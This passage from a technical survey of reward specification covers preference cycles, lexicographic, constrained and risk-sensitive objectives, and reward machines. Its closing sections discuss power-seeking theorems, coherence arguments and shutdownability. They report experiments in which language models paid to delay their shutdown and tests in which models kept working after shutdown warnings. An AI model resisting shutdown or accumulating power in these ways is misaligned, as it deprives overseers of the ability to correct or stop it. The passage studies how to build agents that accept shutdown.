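The usual method also fits one reward to everybody's answers. Suppose one judge's reward for answer A is 4 higher than for answer B, while another's is 1 lower. They choose A with probabilities of 98 and 27 percent. The formula turns the average, 63 percent, into a reward difference of 0.5. The average of their actual differences is 1.5, so the pooled reward is not an average of the judges' individual rewards. If the judges also differed in patience, no fixed discount factor would fit the group for longer sequences.

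Sometimes no single reward fits, even for one-step choices. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers to one prompt. Two thirds of judgments favor the first over the second, two thirds favor the second over the third, and two thirds favor the third over the first. This happens, for example, if three equally large groups of judges rank the answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 and make no errors. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the favored answer in each pair must have a reward ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other. Together, the three differences would require the first answer's reward to be 2.08 higher than itself.

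Dong and colleagues divide the error of a learned reward into a part caused by features too coarse to distinguish some answers and a part caused by disagreements that no single score can fit. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing preference cycles. In tests on three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

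Extra detail is not harmful in itself. A reward can ignore an added feature, so the best reward with that feature available fits the population's judgments at least as well as the best reward without it. In the example with three answers, the best fit gives all of them the same score whether or not the features distinguish them. A rise in error with more features must therefore come from limits on the reward or from how the developer fits it. More detailed descriptions helped restore separability in the examples of promises and marriages, but they cannot turn cyclic preferences into a ranking.

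### Objectives built on comparisons

One response to cycles is to do without a reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov decision contest, which replaces the reward with a margin M(x, y) for every two state-action pairs x and y. A positive margin means that x is preferred to y, and M(y, x) = −M(x, y).

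We compare two policies by picking a random moment from a very long run of each and taking the expected margin between the two moments. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a positive expected margin over it. If the margins are differences in a reward, r(x) − r(y), the optimal policy is the one that maximizes the average reward per step. Otherwise the margins may contain cycles.

For the three answers above, the margin of one answer over another is the share of judgments in its favor minus one half, so each answer beats the next in the cycle by 1/6. Always giving the same answer is not optimal, because another answer beats it. Choosing each answer a third of the time is optimal, because its expected margin against every alternative is 0. This does not show that users would want an assistant that answers at random, but no fixed answer has a majority against both alternatives.

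Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state if the environment meets a standard condition on how its states connect. They also show that a linear program of modest size can find such a policy. For 20 states and three actions, the program has 81 variables, even though there are billions of possible policies. Solving a contest is therefore in the same complexity class as solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a known reward.

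Memory is unnecessary because the objective depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. For the same reason, a contest cannot express Alice's wish for different actions in the two rooms. Mixing her two acceptable policies equally gives the same frequencies as mixing the two unacceptable ones equally, which is why a single reward with a minimum could not express it either. The margin between identical frequencies is 0, so the four margins she needs to be positive add up to 0 and cannot all be positive. A contest also cannot favor alternating between Italian and Thai over tossing a coin every evening if the state leaves out last night's dinner.

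## 2022 to 2026: objectives that drop one of the axioms

Markov decision contests drop transitivity, because their margins can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Other objectives drop continuity, independence, memorylessness or additivity. If someone's preferences still satisfy the vNM axioms, the change-in-utility reward of Bowling and colleagues represents them, and the designer only has to work out how much of the past the agent must remember. If continuity or independence fails, no single reward represents the preferences, however much the agent remembers.

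### Continuity: strict priorities

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that a person whose preferences satisfy the three vNM axioms other than continuity still maximizes expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers. She compares two lists lexicographically, meaning that the first number decides, the second matters only if the first numbers tie, and so on.

Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness and get the usual recursion, but with lists instead of single numbers and a matrix instead of the discount factor. The matrix lets higher-priority numbers affect lower-priority ones, but never the reverse.

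Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the lists are, but an axiom called Safety First does in one case. Under this axiom, there is a disaster so bad that any lottery with any chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Preferences among safe lotteries satisfy all four vNM axioms. Each list then needs only two numbers. A safe outcome has utility (0, u) and the disaster has utility (−1, 0). A plan with a 10 percent chance of disaster that is otherwise worth 20 has expected utility (−0.1, 18). A plan with a 9 percent chance of disaster that is otherwise worth 1 has expected utility (−0.09, 0.91), so it is better because its first number is higher.

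For a future made of steps, suppose the continuation h has utility (u₁, u₂). For any step t that doesn't end the future,

u(t followed by h) = (u₁, (1 + u₁)r(t) + γ(t)u₂)

The chance of avoiding disaster is 1 + u₁, so the step's reward counts only in futures that stay safe. For example, putting a step with reward 5 and factor 1 before the first plan gives (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 18) = (−0.1, 22.5), which matches a 90 percent chance of reward 25.

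The agent can still plan step by step, by keeping the actions with the best first number and choosing among them by the second. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some best policy depends only on the current state, never randomizes and is best from every starting state. Their proof requires every number on the diagonal of the matrix to be below 1, which is not true of the safety number above. An agent with a fixed final step can work backwards from that step without this assumption.

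The obvious objection is that any added risk, however small, outweighs every other good. A delivery robot with this objective would never leave the depot if driving raised the chance of a fatal accident by one in a billion. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill do not have such preferences. In practice, a learning program also estimates risks from data, and two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the second number would hardly ever affect its choice. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priorities suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon. Their other example, which ranks reaching a goal above saving time, seems more promising, because in a maze with no randomness many routes are certain to reach the goal, so they tie exactly.

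They also note that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known. Suppose every deterministic policy either has the lowest possible probability of disaster or exceeds it by at least 0.001, and everything else is worth between 0 and 100. A penalty of more than 100,000 for disaster then selects the same best policy. It doesn't reproduce the whole ranking, because the risks of randomized policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

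*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general result that includes this case. It covers agents with several Markov rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their expected returns on each. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. Apart from degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce rankings that give some rewards strict priority over others, compare policies by their worst return, count how many returns reach a threshold, or maximize one return subject to a minimum on another.

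### Independence: constraints on averages

Under that last rule, the constrained problem, the agent maximizes the expected total of one reward, r₁, while keeping the expected total of another, r₂, at or above a minimum. This violates independence, although it looks like a milder way to put safety first because it allows small risks.

Bowling and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses L or R twice, which gives four histories. The following payoffs, with a minimum of 0 for r₂, reproduce their argument:

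| History | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | 0 |
| RL | 2 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even chance of RL or RR. A averages 1 on r₁ and 0 on r₂, so it meets the minimum. LL does not, so A is better than LL. Mixing each option equally with RR reverses this preference. The mixture with A averages 0.5 on both rewards, while the mixture with LL averages 2 on r₁ and 0 on r₂. Both mixtures meet the minimum, and the one with LL is better because it averages more on r₁.

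Continuity fails too. A is better than RR, and RR is better than LL. Any gamble between A and LL that gives LL some chance falls below the minimum and is worse than RR, while A for sure is better than RR, so there is no break-even point. (Bowling and colleagues' own example for continuity treats RR as breaking the constraint, which conflicts with their example for independence.)

The best policy here tosses a fair coin between LL and RR, for an average of 2 on r₁. A penalty cannot replace the constraint. If the agent maximizes r₁ + λr₂, then LL is worth 4 − λ and RR is worth λ. LL is best when λ is below 2, and RR when λ is above 2. At exactly 2, the coin toss only ties with LL and RR, so the agent could still choose LL, and LL breaks the constraint.

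The agent also has to choose its whole policy at the start and stick to it, rather than plan one step at a time. Suppose the coin has come up L and the agent has taken its first step. Finishing with L would now mean −1 on r₂, so an agent that reapplies the constraint switches to R and ends with LR, which earns 0. If the coin comes up the other way, the best it can do after reapplying the constraint is an even chance of RL or RR, which earns 1 on average. Its overall average falls from 2 to 0.5. The original plan met the constraint only because the +1 in the other branch offset the −1. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best stationary policy can depend on where the agent starts.

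### Inside or outside the average

The car passenger judges a trip by the lower of its scores for speed and energy saving. Two of her plans scored (10, 0) and (0, 10), and a balanced plan scored (4, 4). A coin toss between the first two shows what causes the trouble.

If she takes the lower score of each trip and then averages, the coin toss is worth 0 and she prefers the balanced plan. If she averages each score first and then takes the lower one, the coin toss scores (5, 5) and she prefers it to the balanced plan. Only the first method satisfies independence, because under the second each lopsided plan is worth 0 but an even mixture of the two is worth 5. The second method makes sense for a fleet manager who runs thousands of trips and cares about the totals. It makes little sense for a passenger who takes only one trip.

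Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare both methods in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that every objective that assigns a number to each whole history and ranks policies by the expected number can be written as the expected value of some function of a single discounted return. The proof chooses rewards so that each history has a different return. For example, suppose γ is 0.1, an Italian dinner earns 1 and a Thai dinner earns 2. Italian, Thai, Italian then has a return of 1.21, whose digits identify the three dinners, so the function can assign that history any value. Nobody could write down or optimize such a function in general, so results on what an objective "can express" should be read with caution.

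Applying a function after averaging makes it possible to express other goals. A designer may want a particular history to have at least a 50 percent chance, but not care how far the chance exceeds 50 percent. No assignment of numbers to histories can express this goal, because any number that made the history worth pursuing would also make a higher chance of it better.

### Independence: aversion to risk

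A designer who dislikes risk might subtract a penalty for variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

value = E[G] − c × Var(G)

where G is the return. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to add 0 or 1. If both rewards are equally likely, always adding 1 gives an average of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Adding whichever number it did not receive gives exactly 1 every time, which is better if c is above 2. The agent must then remember its first reward.

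Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of their temporal axiom and suggest including the first reward in the state. That fixes the memory problem, but the penalty has a worse fault. The agent prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0. If each is mixed evenly with a sure 0, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.5 − 0.25c, while the second remains a sure 0. If c is above 2, the first mixture is worth less than 0, so the agent would now prefer the sure 0.

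Conditional value at risk never does that. It is the average over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share α of the probability:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(τ) dτ

where q(τ) is the return that the agent stays at or below with probability τ. Let α be one half. A sure 2 is worth 2, and an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth 0, because the worst half of its outcomes are all 0. Now mix each evenly with a sure 5. The first mixture is still worth 2. In the second, the worst half consists of the 0s and an equal share of 5s, for an average of 2.5. The preference has reversed, so this measure violates independence as well.

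*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) examines whether an agent can plan for such objectives step by step when the return is an undiscounted total over a fixed number of steps. If the state contains nothing about past rewards, planning backwards can exactly maximize only the mean and exponential utility, even when the algorithm tracks the whole distribution of future returns. With any other utility function, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected.

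Measuring the risk of a fixed policy is easier than finding the least risky one. A program can compute the variance exactly by working backwards. It can estimate conditional value at risk by storing an approximate distribution, and Marthe and colleagues prove that the error grows at most with the square of the number of steps.

Rewriting the reward doesn't help either. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards with the same fixed discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all conceivable endless histories identically, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no Markov reward can turn the return into its logarithm, square root or exponential utility. (The recursion for exponential utility in an earlier section doesn't contradict this, because it applies to undiscounted totals and has a variable discount factor.) Such a reward may exist in a particular environment,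 where many histories are impossible, but the designer would need to know the environment in detail to find it.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs its condition on the discount factor, but the following example shows that it needs some condition. Suppose γ is 0.1, and three actions have rewards of 0, 1 and 3 in one case and 0, 2 and 3 in another. Both cases rank histories identically, because the earliest difference between two histories outweighs everything after it. But the middle action followed by zeros is worth a third as much as the best action followed by zeros in the first case, and two thirds as much in the second.

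### Independence for chance but not for choice

Pitis's 2026 paper, which applies independence to events in the environment but not to the agent's own choices, derives both the usual bonus for random choice and the usual way of randomizing. Let Q(a) be the value of action a. Besides the vNM axioms for chance and dynamic consistency, the main requirements are:

- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values.
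- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable.
- Better actions get higher probabilities, and improving an action never makes the situation worse.

With at least three actions, these hold exactly when, for some positive number β,

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

V = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(b))

where V is the value of the situation and the sums run over all actions. V equals the average value of the chosen action plus 1/β times the entropy, −ΣP(b) ln P(b), which measures how spread out the choice is.

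The first formula follows from comparing three actions. If a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, the ratio for d₁ times the ratio for d₂ must equal the ratio for d₁ + d₂, which is true only if the ratio is an exponential function of the difference. For the second formula, the loss from removing an action must depend only on its probability p, and adding the actions one at a time must give the same total in any order. Given the first formula, the loss must then be −ln(1 − p)/β.

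Suppose two actions are each worth 10 and β is 1. The agent takes each half the time, and losing one would lower the situation's value by ln 2, or about 0.69. The situation is therefore worth about 10.69, but it would be worth 10 if the environment chose between the same two results by coin toss. Pitis interprets the difference as the value of being able to choose.

This reading is plausible when the actions really differ. But ten copies of the same action are worth ln 10, or about 2.30, more than one copy, so the agent would give up reward to reach a place with many redundant options. Copies also distort its choices. In Pitis's example, a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of them paraphrases of each other, gives the paraphrases about 91 percent of the probability. Pitis suggests grouping similar actions and choosing between groups first. The proof relies heavily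 on the second requirement, as Pitis acknowledges, and the axioms do not determine β.

Planning stays simple because the agent only replaces the maximum over actions with the formula for V. The agent gives up some ordinary return, but at most ln n/(β(1 − γ)) with n actions and a fixed discount factor γ. Raising β never lowers the ordinary return.

### Memorylessness: when a finite memory is enough

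A reward machine is closely related to the automaton for the dragon task. It has a finite number of stages, a rule that determines the next stage after each step, and a reward function for each move between stages. Two stages, "last had Italian" and "last had Thai", are enough for the diner who wants variety. As before, the reward is Markov once the state includes the stage.

Two histories can share a stage if the person ranks all continuations the same way after both. A finite machine is enough if this sorts all histories into finitely many groups. (If the discount factor has to be fixed, the differences between continuations must also matter equally after every history in a group.) Suppose a robot lends out tools and should collect exactly as many as it has lent. It must behave differently for each number of tools still out, so no finite machine works if that number has no limit. If there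 are only 20 tools, 21 stages are enough.

Discounting makes a finite memory nearly sufficient in theory. Suppose a history-dependent reward is always between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9. A machine that records the first 66 steps completely and gives no reward after that computes every discounted total to within about 0.1 percent of the maximum. But even with only two possible dinners at each step, the machine would need more than 10¹⁹ stages, so a designer needs to know whether a small memory is enough.

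Discounting prevents reward machines from expressing some goals, however much memory they have. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements such as "the robot eventually presses the button", and an agent's goal can be to maximize the probability that such a statement is true. A robot that presses the button with probability 0.01 at each step achieves this goal with probability 1, as does one that presses with probability 0.5. A robot that never presses has probability 0. If a reward machine gives 1 for the first press, with a discount factor of 0.9, the first robot gets 0.09 on average and the second gets 0.91. Subramani and colleagues prove that a discounted reward machine always gives nearly equal values to nearly identical policies. It therefore can't rate all the pressing robots equally, however rarely they press, and still rate the idle one lower. An undiscounted reward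 of 1 for the first press would express this goal.

Memory also doesn't help with goals about what could have happened. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot can satisfy this without ever returning, so a record of its actions doesn't show whether it obeyed. In a known building, the designer can list the rooms from which the robot can't get back and penalize each one, but the list becomes wrong if somebody fits a new lock. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

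Such a task breaks the assumption that goals concern only what happens, as did the employer's wish for a guard who would raise the alarm if there were a fire. It may still be useful, because a robot trained in a simulator to avoid rooms from which it could quickly reach danger should cope better with errors in the simulator than one trained only to avoid the danger.

### Addition: maximum, minimum and mean

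Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, leave the rewards alone and change how the agent combines them. Their method covers any summary that the agent can compute backwards, one reward at a time. For a discounted maximum, the rule is

M = max(r, γM′)

where M′ is the discounted maximum of the remaining rewards. For the can-collecting robot's rewards of 2, 0 and 3 with γ = 0.9, the last step gives 3, the last two give max(0, 2.7) = 2.7, and all three give max(2, 2.43) = 2.43. The alternative plan, with four cans at once and nothing afterwards, has a maximum of 4. The robot would therefore switch to that plan, although the sum and the mean both favor the first one.

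Some summaries need more than one number. For the mean, the agent keeps a count and a sum and divides at the end. For the variance, it also keeps the sum of the squares.

These rules resemble the aggregators in Koopmans's recursive utility, and they can work just as well when the future is certain. But the agent can pick the best continuation at each step only if putting the same reward before two continuations never reverses their ranking. The mean can reverse it. One step with a reward of 4 has a higher mean than three steps with 3.5 each, but if a step with reward 0 comes first, the means are 2 and about 2.63, so the longer continuation ranks higher.

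Maximizing the peak reward is harder when rewards are random. Suppose the agent gets 2 now and then 0 or 4 at even odds. The larger of 2 and the expected next reward is 2, but the expected maximum is 3, because half the time the maximum is 4. Tang and colleagues report that an early method for maximizing the peak reward, from 2006, treated these two quantities as the same. The right choice can also depend on past rewards. An agent offered a sure 3 or an even chance of 0 or 4 should take the sure 3 if it has received nothing yet. If it has already received a 3, it should gamble, because the gamble gives an expected maximum of 3.5 and the sure 3 adds nothing. Adding the highest reward so far to the state removes this dependence on the past. Tang and colleagues keep the original state and leave the mismatch between the two quantities for further work.

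In their experiments, the choice of summary changed how a simulated lunar lander behaved. Trained on the discounted sum of rewards, it landed smoothly. With the discounted maximum, it fired its engines aggressively and was more likely to crash, and with the minimum it descended cautiously. When the variance of the rewards was subtracted from the sum, the lander hovered until the mission ended instead of landing, because a landing produces one large reward, a crash produces one large penalty, and either one increases the variance.

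### Goals about the distribution of returns

An agent may also want a particular total. A thermostat should keep the temperature near a target, and a game program that plays with children might aim to win by a little. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* treats these and many other goals in one way, by adding a single number, the stock, to the state. After each reward r, the stock c becomes

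c′ = (c + r)/γ

Suppose the can-collecting robot's goal is a discounted total as close to 5 as possible, with γ = 0.9. It starts with a stock of −5. After it collects two cans, its stock is (−5 + 2)/0.9 ≈ −3.33, so the rest of its discounted rewards should add up to 3.33. Dividing by γ puts the remaining target in the units of the next step, so the robot can plan as if it were starting afresh.

This works only if multiplying every total by γ leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. Distance from the target meets this condition, but exponential utility does not when γ is below 1, for the same reason that a year's delay made the person with exponential utility less averse to risk.

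Conditional value at risk also fits, because it can be written as the highest value, over all numbers b, of

b + E[min(G − b, 0)]/α

For any given b, this is the expected value of a function of the total, so an agent with a starting stock of −b can plan for it. The designer then searches for the best b. In the earlier mixture of a sure 5 with an even chance of 0 or 10, the best b is 5, which gives 5 − 1.25/0.5 = 2.5 as before. The agent must keep the b it began with, because if it chose a new one halfway, it might abandon its plan.

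The method also works with neural networks. One trained program played the Atari game Pong to different final scores, depending on the stock its designers gave it at the start. When the goal is the expected value of a function of the total, one could go back to an ordinary reward, equal at each step to the change in that function's value. This is Bowling and colleagues' history-dependent reward, except that the agent needs to remember only a running total.

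### Choosing between objectives

Subramani and colleagues put 17 kinds of objective into one map and settled, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. Five of the kinds can each express a ranking that the other four cannot:

- reward machines
- linear temporal logic
- long-run average reward, which ignores anything that happens only early on
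- a function applied to the expected return
- rewards with a bonus or penalty for how the agent randomizes, which include the entropy bonus

The most expressive kinds of objective on the map are probably impractical. A general objective with several rewards may need one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 1,200 rewards for 20 states and three actions. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no kind is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimize.

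An ordinary reward can express more goals than the map shows, because the map keeps the description of the state fixed, allows only policies that depend on the current state, and assumes fixed discount factors. A designer who can add last night's dinner or a running total to the state can express many of the goals that the map rules out. A richer state does not help with strict priorities or constraints on averages.

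| Axiom dropped | Objective | Does step-by-step planning survive? | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Strict priorities | Yes, with lists of numbers | None |
| Independence (and continuity) | Maximum return subject to a minimum on another average | No, the agent must settle the whole policy at the start | None, but the policy may have to randomize |
| Independence | Conditional value at risk | Yes, once the designer has fixed b | Running total |
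| Independence, for the agent's own choices only | Entropy bonus | Yes, with a different formula for the value of a choice | None |
| Memorylessness | Reward machine | Yes, in the larger state | The current stage |
| Addition | Highest reward | Yes if nothing is left to chance, otherwise only in the larger state | Highest reward so far |
| Addition | Total close to a target | Yes, in the larger state | Running total |

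## What goals without an additive form would change in AI agents

An agent given one of these objectives might not keep it, although its designer assumes it will. People in AI safety have long argued that capable agents end up with consistent preferences because inconsistent ones put them at a disadvantage. If the same pressure favored additive reward, goals without an additive form might not last.

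### Whether agents face pressure towards a sum

The coherence argument starts from money pumps, like the circle of trades in which an agent with intransitive preferences loses money. A capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, so it should obey the vNM axioms and maximize expected utility. Supporters usually add that such an agent would gather resources and resist shutdown.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the opening premise as advice to give consistent values to whatever you care about and maximize "the expected sum of those values". Money-pump arguments don't justify the word "sum", because a diner who wants variety loses no money as long as she remembers last night's dinner.

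Grace was answering the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had argued that the vNM axioms rule out almost no behavior. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches at each step and 0 to the rest. This robot has no use for resources.

Additive reward doesn't rule out the twitching robot either, since a reward of 1 per twitch is a Markov reward. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* points out that any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards if we can freely set the reward at every step. Its theorem avoids this by assigning value only to the final state. So an agent plans ahead because its goal depends on distant results, and a sum of rewards over steps may or may not depend on them.

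Grace still thinks the coherence argument describes a real force towards goal-directed behavior. Another reply is that people train agents to get results, and that this training would remove preferences for twitching or trading in circles. That seems largely right, but it is a claim about training, and money-pump arguments add little support for it.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges a different premise of the argument, completeness. He describes someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint. No three utilities fit these choices, because pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint, whose utilities differ. Such a person can be money-pumped. She could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio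 for plain mint, and end up with something worse than she had.

She avoids the loss by deciding in advance never to accept plain mint after giving up the chips, and sticking to that decision. Some philosophers consider this irrational because they think a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. Their premise is very close to memorylessness, so at this point the argument relies on memorylessness instead of supporting it. Thornley replies that someone building an agent only needs to know whether the agent can make a plan and stick to it.

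Even if every money-pump argument worked, together they would establish only the four vNM axioms, and a history-dependent reward can represent any preferences that obey those axioms. Separability and memorylessness need separate justification. The pressure towards them is practical, because an agent has to store whatever its goal refers to and standard learning programs are designed for a Markov reward.

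### Patience and power

The discount factor affects how much an agent gains from keeping its options open. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms. Once it picks a room, it stays there forever. The off state, the hallway and each room give a reward per step, and we draw each reward at random between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next step, so it prefers the hallway to the off state half the time. As γ approaches 1, the hallway itself stops mattering and the agent compares the off state with the best of three rooms, so it prefers to stay on 75 percent of the time. Between these extremes, the chance that it prefers to stay on is 0.5 + 0.25γ. At γ = 0.9, that chance is 72.5 percent, and it would be 94 percent with a hundred rooms.

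Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalize this. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where V\* is the value of acting optimally from s, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and E averages over reward functions. The off state has power 1/2 and the hallway has power 3/4. Turner and colleagues prove that certain symmetries in an environment make it optimal, for most reward functions, to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down have these symmetries.

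The theorem is about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave its extension to trained agents for later work. It also counts reward functions, although nobody draws a reward function at random. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) raises this objection to a related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that an agent never met in training. Their proof takes a reward function that favors shutdown and swaps the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. If γ is high enough, the new reward function no longer favors shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training leaves both reward functions equally likely, so the probability of shutdown is at most one half.

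Thorstad answers that training gives some evidence about how a model will behave in new cases. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. This seems a good objection to the assumption of equal odds, but it doesn't show how well today's training covers requests to shut down.

Other critics question whether agents will pursue power just because it is useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power serves many goals, but doubts that this idea predicts much unless we know the agent's goals, with a partial exception for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power.

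Giving up the sum wouldn't remove the tendency to stay on. The example has four complete futures, one in which the agent is off and three that go through the hallway. If each has its own random utility, staying on is best 75 percent of the time, and the designer has no discount factor to lower. However, that figure depends on how we describe the futures. If the agent can still blink one of three lights while it is off, and we count each light as a different future, there are three futures on each side and the tendency disappears. The twitching robot's goal depends on that kind of detail.

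A designer who keeps additive reward could make the agent less patient by lowering the discount factor γ, but a very impatient agent would be useless for long projects. At γ = 0.9, a result 100 steps away has about 1/38,000 of the weight of an immediate one. Impatience may not make the agent harmless, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that shortsighted optimal policies might still accumulate short-term power.

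### Goals that an agent can finish

A designer could instead give the agent a goal it can complete. For example, a can-collecting robot could have utility 1 if it brings in at least ten cans, and 0 otherwise. A fixed reward per can doesn't represent this goal, but if the state includes a running total, the reward can be 1 for the tenth can and 0 for every other can. A robot that counts perfectly then has no reason to collect an eleventh.

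Now suppose that one in twenty of the objects the robot picks up isn't really a can, and the robot can't tell which. With ten objects, the probability that it has succeeded is 60 percent. With eleven it is 90 percent, with twelve 98 percent and with thirteen 99.7 percent. Every extra object raises the probability a little, so the robot never stops, even though the goal has an upper limit. Recounting the pile or guarding it would also raise the probability.

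A small penalty for effort changes this. If each object carries a penalty of 0.01, the robot stops at thirteen, because a fourteenth would raise the probability by only 0.003. But the penalty limits only the behavior that the designer thought to penalize.

The designer could also tell the robot that a 95 percent chance of success is enough, and it would stop at twelve. This rule violates independence. The robot is indifferent between a 96 and a 98 percent chance, but if a coin toss decides whether it gets that chance or no chance at all, it prefers the 98 percent chance. It is also indifferent among all plans with at least a 95 percent chance of success, some of which may be destructive.

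Limiting the reward at each step is different from limiting the total. A thermostat that receives a reward of 1 for every minute at the right temperature can never receive more than 1 a minute, but another minute of operation always adds to its total. This additive reward therefore still gives it an incentive to stay on, even though the reward per minute is limited.

### No preference about length

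Thornley proposes to directly remove an agent's stake in when it is shut down. The length of a future is the number of steps before somebody shuts the agent down. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short future and a long one, slightly improving the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and slightly improving the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. Any goal that assigns one number to each future has this problem, whether or not the number is a sum.

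Thornley therefore drops completeness. The agent should have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a future. It has no preference between futures of different lengths, however good or bad either is, and in practice it picks a length at random. Thornley shows that, under POST and some further conditions, an agent comparing lotteries that can end at the same set of lengths adds up what it expects to achieve at each length and ignores how likely each length is.

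For example, an agent writing a speech might have a 60 percent chance of an early shutdown, which would give the speech a score of 4, and a 40 percent chance of a late one, which would give it a 9. With some effort, the agent could change these chances to 30 and 70 percent, but the scores would drop to 3 and 8. The expected score would rise from 6.0 to 6.5, so an agent that maximizes expected score would make the effort. A POST agent would compare 4 + 9 with 3 + 8, so it would leave the chances alone.

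To train such agents, the designers have them repeat a task many times without remembering earlier attempts. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use tasks in which an agent collects coins in a grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin of value c on attempt i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could collect in a future of the length it chose, k is the number of possible lengths, a is the number of times it has chosen this length before, and λ is a constant below 1. If λ is 0.9 and there are two possible lengths, an agent that chose the long future on its first two attempts gets 0.9 times the usual reward for choosing it again and 1.11 times the usual reward for switching. The agent can't remember its choices, so it can't alternate between the lengths, and it does best by choosing at random. The reward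 depends on the history of attempts, but it trains an agent whose preferences no reward represents.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this with simple agents in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues used neural networks and tested them in grids the networks had not seen. In the June 2026 version of their paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, ordinarily trained agents always settled on one length, while the new agents varied their choice about as much as someone who picks one length 79 percent of the time. The new agents also collected 74 percent of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the ordinarily trained agents. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this and suspect that choosing at random prevents overfitting.

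They also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices between shorter and longer tasks. They then gave the models 500 problems like the one about the speech, where, unlike in the training problems, the models can only shift probabilities.

| Model | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | Problems where paying was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 62% | 59% |
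| Qwen, after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 23% | 0% |

Extra randomness alone can't explain the change, because it would have moved the averages towards 50 percent. But a 30 percent chance of giving up score to influence shutdown is still far from the zero that the theory requires. Llama also overgeneralized, becoming reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length. And the models only chose from labeled options in a short text, which is very different from being an agent with real means of resisting shutdown.

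Thorstad objects to how POST agents perform. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short future, or press a button to get a long future and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100 coins. A POST agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares each agent only with the best possible result at the length it chose. Thorstad compares this to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid.

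Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their measure and ordinary usefulness. How much this gap matters depends on how often an agent should extend its own operation. A POST agent can still take longer over a task within the time it has, but it won't give up anything to get more time, even when its user would happily grant it.

Thorstad thinks the problem may not need such a drastic solution, and gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat the thing until it hears the command. Likewise, an agent asked to shut down learns that continuing may be dangerous, and it may also care about respecting the request. Thorstad cites tests in which some models kept working on math problems after a warning that the next one would trigger their shutdown. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained how to comply, three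 leading models stopped resisting.

### Records and later selves

A preference for honoring requests has the same structure as the promise to help a friend move. In both cases, whether an action is good depends on an earlier event. The agent therefore needs a record of that event, which gives it a reason to care about the record.

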